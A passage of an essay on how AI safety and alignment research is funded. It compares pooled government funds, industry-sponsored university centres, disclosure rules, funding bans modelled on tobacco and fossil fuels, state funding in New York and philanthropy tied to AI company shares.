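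The AI Security Institute chose the general subject, alignment, and researchers proposed the projects. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. In one, economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

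OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only pays for additional projects that have already passed review. The timing supports this for the first round. Researchers applied before OpenAI announced its grant, so they could hardly have written their proposals to please it, though they knew that Anthropic and Amazon were donors. Applicants to the second round, planned for summer 2026, also knew about OpenAI's grant.

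OpenAI's share of the fund is also fairly small, at 21 per cent. If the 60 projects split the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000 and OpenAI's money would cover about 12 grants. A researcher who annoyed OpenAI would risk much less than one at a centre funded by OpenAI alone.

The fund still has links to the companies and to its own grant holders. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven advisers, one of whom works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants. Neither the institute nor the government explained in these announcements what part the advisers played in choosing projects, or whether Bengio stood aside when LawZero's proposal came up. BP's institute at Berkeley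 had a similar problem, because most of the professors who recommended projects also led some.

A pooled fund keeps donors from choosing individual projects, but donors still choose which fund to join. AI companies already publish a great deal on alignment, so OpenAI had little reason to want a fund on a different subject. The British government has its own interest in alignment research, which its ministers describe as a way to build trust and encourage people to use AI. A study of whether teenagers should use chatbots less would probably not qualify for money from an alignment fund.

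Competition also takes up researchers' time. If each of the 740 or so failed applications took one person a week, together they took about 14 years of work. The grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million, pay for projects and cannot keep a whole centre running.

Control of a fund can pass to an industry body if the outside organisation managing it closes, as happened with the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund with several philanthropists in October 2023, under the management of the Meridian Institute. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies had founded, then took over the management, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

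The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. There is no sign that it has steered grants to suit its members, and the narrow scope may reflect how little money is left. But the Forum, which is the donors' association, now manages a fund that an outsider used to run. This case and that of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose independence was mostly formal, show that founding documents need to cover what happens later. Donors could name a successor to the outside manager in advance, such as a public research council. An outside manager that charged 10 per cent would take $1 million of a $10 million fund away from research.

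### Terms for a sponsored centre

A university that negotiates with a single company has no intermediary, so its independence depends more on the contract. The energy and tobacco cases suggest four terms to include.

First, academics should hold a majority of votes on the board that makes the final choice of projects, and the sponsor should have no separate right to approve each award. Second, outside experts should score all proposals, including those that an internal committee would otherwise discard. These terms protect the research agenda only within the subject set by the contract, so they would not have helped a Berkeley professor who wanted BP to fund solar power research.

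Third, researchers need a right to publish that does not depend on the company's consent. Carnegie Mellon's 90-day limit would give the sponsor time to read a paper and file a patent or fix a dangerous flaw. The sponsor could remove its own secrets, but the contract should not, like Virginia Commonwealth University's, define the researchers' results as secret. Researchers should also be free to tell readers that the sponsor removed something. However, a company that cannot control what researchers publish may give them less access.

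The fourth term protects students if the sponsor leaves. Protecting a five-year doctorate can require four years' notice, which few companies would agree to give. A centre can get the same protection by setting aside the full cost of each doctorate when the student starts. For example, a company that pays $2 million a year can fund four new students a year, at $500,000 each over five years. If the company leaves after three years, all 12 students can finish.

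The drawback is a slow start. In the first year, the centre would spend only $400,000 on its four students and put $1.6 million in reserve. A centre that spent the money as it arrived could employ 20 people at once. The contract must also stop the company from reclaiming the reserve.

Some sponsors will reject such terms, and the centre may then never open. BP accepted a Berkeley bid that included an academic majority, then negotiated the majority away. But it let Princeton's researchers allocate its money for 25 years, so a university has reason to ask for such terms. Peer review also has a drawback, because reviewers can be wary of odd ideas. A former director of a Stanford affiliates programme told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that company fees let researchers try an idea "a little too crazy for a proposal".

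Terms that protect independence also need to be enforced. Stanford has long had rules meant to protect faculty control of its affiliates programmes. In *DRAFT Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education*, Brest, Satz and colleagues (2024) found that many of a random selection of programme websites lacked required information. Many of the faculty they interviewed did not know the rules or believed that nobody enforced them. In *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*, the student newspaper The Stanford Daily reports that it asked all 18 faculty members of the Stanford AI Lab about the lab's affiliates programme. None would discuss it, and some had never heard of it.

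The lapses may have done little harm. Stanford University's *Update on Federal research funding and Industrial Affiliate Program Review* reports that a later review of 52 programmes found "reasonable compliance", failings that were mostly minor, and proper faculty control of research priorities. However, the university was reviewing itself, and outsiders cannot easily check its conclusion because the full report requires a login (*Stanford Industrial Affiliate Review Project*).

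Stanford's overhead charges give companies and professors a reason to stretch the rules. The university adds 55 per cent to the cost of sponsored research for overheads, but only 8 per cent to research paid for by affiliates' fees. A company with $1 million to spend therefore gets about $645,000 of research through a sponsored contract and about $926,000 through an affiliates programme. The lower charge is for pooled money that no member directs. Some programmes, including the one at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, sell "research tokens" that let a member support a particular topic or professor. Brest and colleagues advised the university to scrutinise these tokens, because they can turn a membership into a cheap sponsored contract.

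### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure would have been the easiest way to settle many disputes about sponsored centres. When Brest and colleagues began work, they found information about the affiliates programmes "scattered and incomplete". In January 2024 Stanford's sustainability school began to publish what each member paid to each programme.

Programmes with at least one fossil fuel company among their members received about $7.6 million a year, of which fossil fuel companies paid about $5.5 million, or 72 per cent. The largest programme got only a third of its money from them, while some smaller ones got most or all of it. An average for the whole school would have hidden how dependent some programmes were. Campos (2025), in *Stanford Students’ Say on Fossil Fuel Funding*, put the companies' total at about $10 million, so people can still disagree about the numbers after accounts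 are published.

Knowing who paid for research helps readers judge its findings. Brest and colleagues suggested that papers list the companies in a programme, since readers learn very little from the programme's name alone.

The argument that acknowledging funders mitigates whatever bias funding causes is partly true of findings, but disclosure does not help readers account for studies that nobody did. If a centre discloses that one company supplies 70 per cent of its budget, readers can be sceptical when the centre calls that company's model safe, but they have no way to know that the director dropped a plan to study addiction.

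To make changes in its research agenda visible, a centre would have to publish the proposals it rejected as well as those it funded. This could embarrass applicants and give their ideas to rivals, but the centre could avoid most of the harm by publishing only each proposal's topic, its score from outside reviewers and the final decision.

Disclosing funding takes staff time, deters donors who will give only in private, and can lead readers to dismiss good work because of who paid for it. These drawbacks are small compared with those of the other safeguards, which is a good argument for making disclosure a minimum requirement. However, disclosure does not make a centre any less dependent on its sponsor.

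### Refusing the money

A university that refuses a company's money prevents the company from gaining financial influence over topics, findings and publication, and does not risk losing that funding later. The main precedent is refusing tobacco funding. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025), by researchers at a tobacco control organisation, identified 23 universities with relevant policies. Eighteen banned tobacco funding entirely, and others made exceptions for some disciplines. The search looked for institutions with policies, so it does not show what share of all universities have a ban.

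Stanford's Faculty Senate rejected a ban on tobacco money in 2007 by 21 votes to 10. John Hennessy, then the university's president, warned that a ban would set a precedent for refusing money from the US Department of Defense or from oil companies. Fifteen years later, students demanded a ban on oil money even without that precedent.

The students belonged to a coalition that wanted the new sustainability school to reject fossil fuel funding. In December 2022 the university set up a committee, led by the law professor Paul Brest and the philosopher Debra Satz, to examine the question. Supporters of a ban argued that oil money draws researchers away from renewable energy, biases their results and lends respectability to companies that have misled the public about climate change.

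The committee advised against a general ban in June 2024. Stanford's rules let scholars seek support from any source and forbid "institutional orthodoxy", meaning an official position on a contested issue that might inhibit staff who disagree. The committee argued that administrators would have to take such a position to judge whether an oil company had a credible plan to cut its emissions.

The committee's reply on the research agenda was less convincing. It held that a ban would violate professors' right to choose their subjects, and that professors' own judgement was the proper check on distortion. But industrial selection can shift a field even when every professor's judgement is sound. The committee argued more persuasively that researchers could get ample money for renewable energy elsewhere. That argument looks weaker now, because by late July 2025 Stanford had received notices ending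 72 federal grants in various subjects and had not persuaded the agencies to reinstate them.

In the Coalition for a True School of Sustainability's *Committee releases uninspired report. But this isn’t the end*, the students replied that academic freedom must also protect researchers from donors. They doubted that Shell would keep funding a programme that chose to study the harms of oil drilling. Both sides had identified a real loss of freedom. A ban stops professors from taking money they want, while dependence on a company can discourage them from pursuing the studies they want. The committee gave much more weight to the freedom lost through a ban.

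The Stanford committee left open the possibility of refusing some companies' funding. The fees that companies pay as affiliates resemble gifts, which Stanford can turn down to protect its reputation. In 2021 the university stopped taking such fees from the Chinese company Huawei because of national security concerns. The committee also thought Stanford might exclude a company that had consistently falsified scientific results, if it could find objective criteria for doing so.

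Stanford's leaders endorsed the report. According to Stanford News (2024), the response consisted of published funding data, reviews of the affiliates programmes, research on the move away from fossil fuels and a law school course on disinformation. The course produced Abraham, Chaturvedi and colleagues' *Dissociation from Companies Engaged in Misleading Communications* (2025). As of August 2025, the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education updates* lists the recommendation on dissociation as accepted but names no company that the university has cut ties with.

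Between 2022 and 2024, Princeton barred 2,371 companies active in thermal coal or tar sands from its investments and research funding, but only 29 of them had any current or recent financial relationship with the university. Its trustees declined to exclude other companies for spreading disinformation, and BP continued to fund research there until the end of 2025.

A ban would have cost Stanford more. Fossil fuel companies provided $5.5 million a year, enough for 55 doctoral students at $100,000 each if it all went to students. Foreign students would have suffered most, since the committee found that some had no other funding. In Campos's survey of 408 Stanford students, 78 per cent thought fossil fuel money biased or influenced research, but 59 per cent thought the university would struggle to replace it. Three-quarters of the respondents were undergraduates, so the survey is weaker evidence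 of the views of students whose research places were at stake.

A ban on AI companies' money would be harder to justify than one on tobacco money, because no court has ruled against AI companies as one did against the cigarette makers. Safety researchers would also still depend on the companies for permission to study unreleased models. A university could instead refuse a company's money only for tests of that company's own products and accept it for general research, though someone else would then have to pay for the tests.

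### Public money

New York State has offered to pay for some of that work. On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) describes plans to bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state to test frontier systems. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia are the interim directors. The researchers will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million project with public and private funding.

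Governor Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that the centre's researchers will ask whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. No company has to approve those questions, so the arrangement protects the agenda and the findings better than a contract with a sponsor could.

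The researchers will still need a company's cooperation, or a legal power to demand access, to test a model the company uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to meet safety and reporting standards. Their reports may help the researchers decide what to test, but are no substitute for access to the model. The researchers also come from universities that may take AI companies' money, so the centre will need its own rules on conflicts of interest.

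Public money can stop as suddenly as a company's, as Stanford's cancelled federal grants show. The Binghamton centre is part of one governor's programme, and the next governor may have other priorities. The centre also uses scarce expertise. If 80 researchers each give it one day a week, the state gains the equivalent of 16 full-time testers, but the researchers' universities lose the same amount of time for other research.

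### Philanthropy and AI companies' shares

Philanthropists can support work that neither companies nor politicians want, but their next large source of money may be the success of AI companies. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

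Like Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion, this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates the situation for the money safety researchers have now. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Cari Tuna, who founded it with Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that just over $200 million of this came from donors other than the two of them. Most of the money therefore still came from one couple, which creates a different dependence, on their priorities.

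Anthropic's listing in November made the forecast more plausible. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the 5 per cent of shares that Anthropic has promised to its public benefit fund would be worth $75 billion. At $2 trillion they would be worth $100 billion, so a change in the share price could add or remove more money than safety philanthropists have ever given.

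The new donors differ in how independent they are of the AI companies. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic's benefit fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a university should treat its grants as company money. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints the company's board, so the two are tied just as closely. Anthropic's founders and employees have more freedom with their own shares, but they would still lose money if research led governments to restrict Anthropic's products.

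Selling the shares soon after receiving them would remove much of this conflict. Suppose a foundation receives $1 billion of AI shares and sells them at once. If the price then falls by 80 per cent, the foundation still has $1 billion for research instead of $200 million. If the price doubles, the foundation has given up another $1 billion, which could have paid for 2,000 doctorates at $500,000 each.
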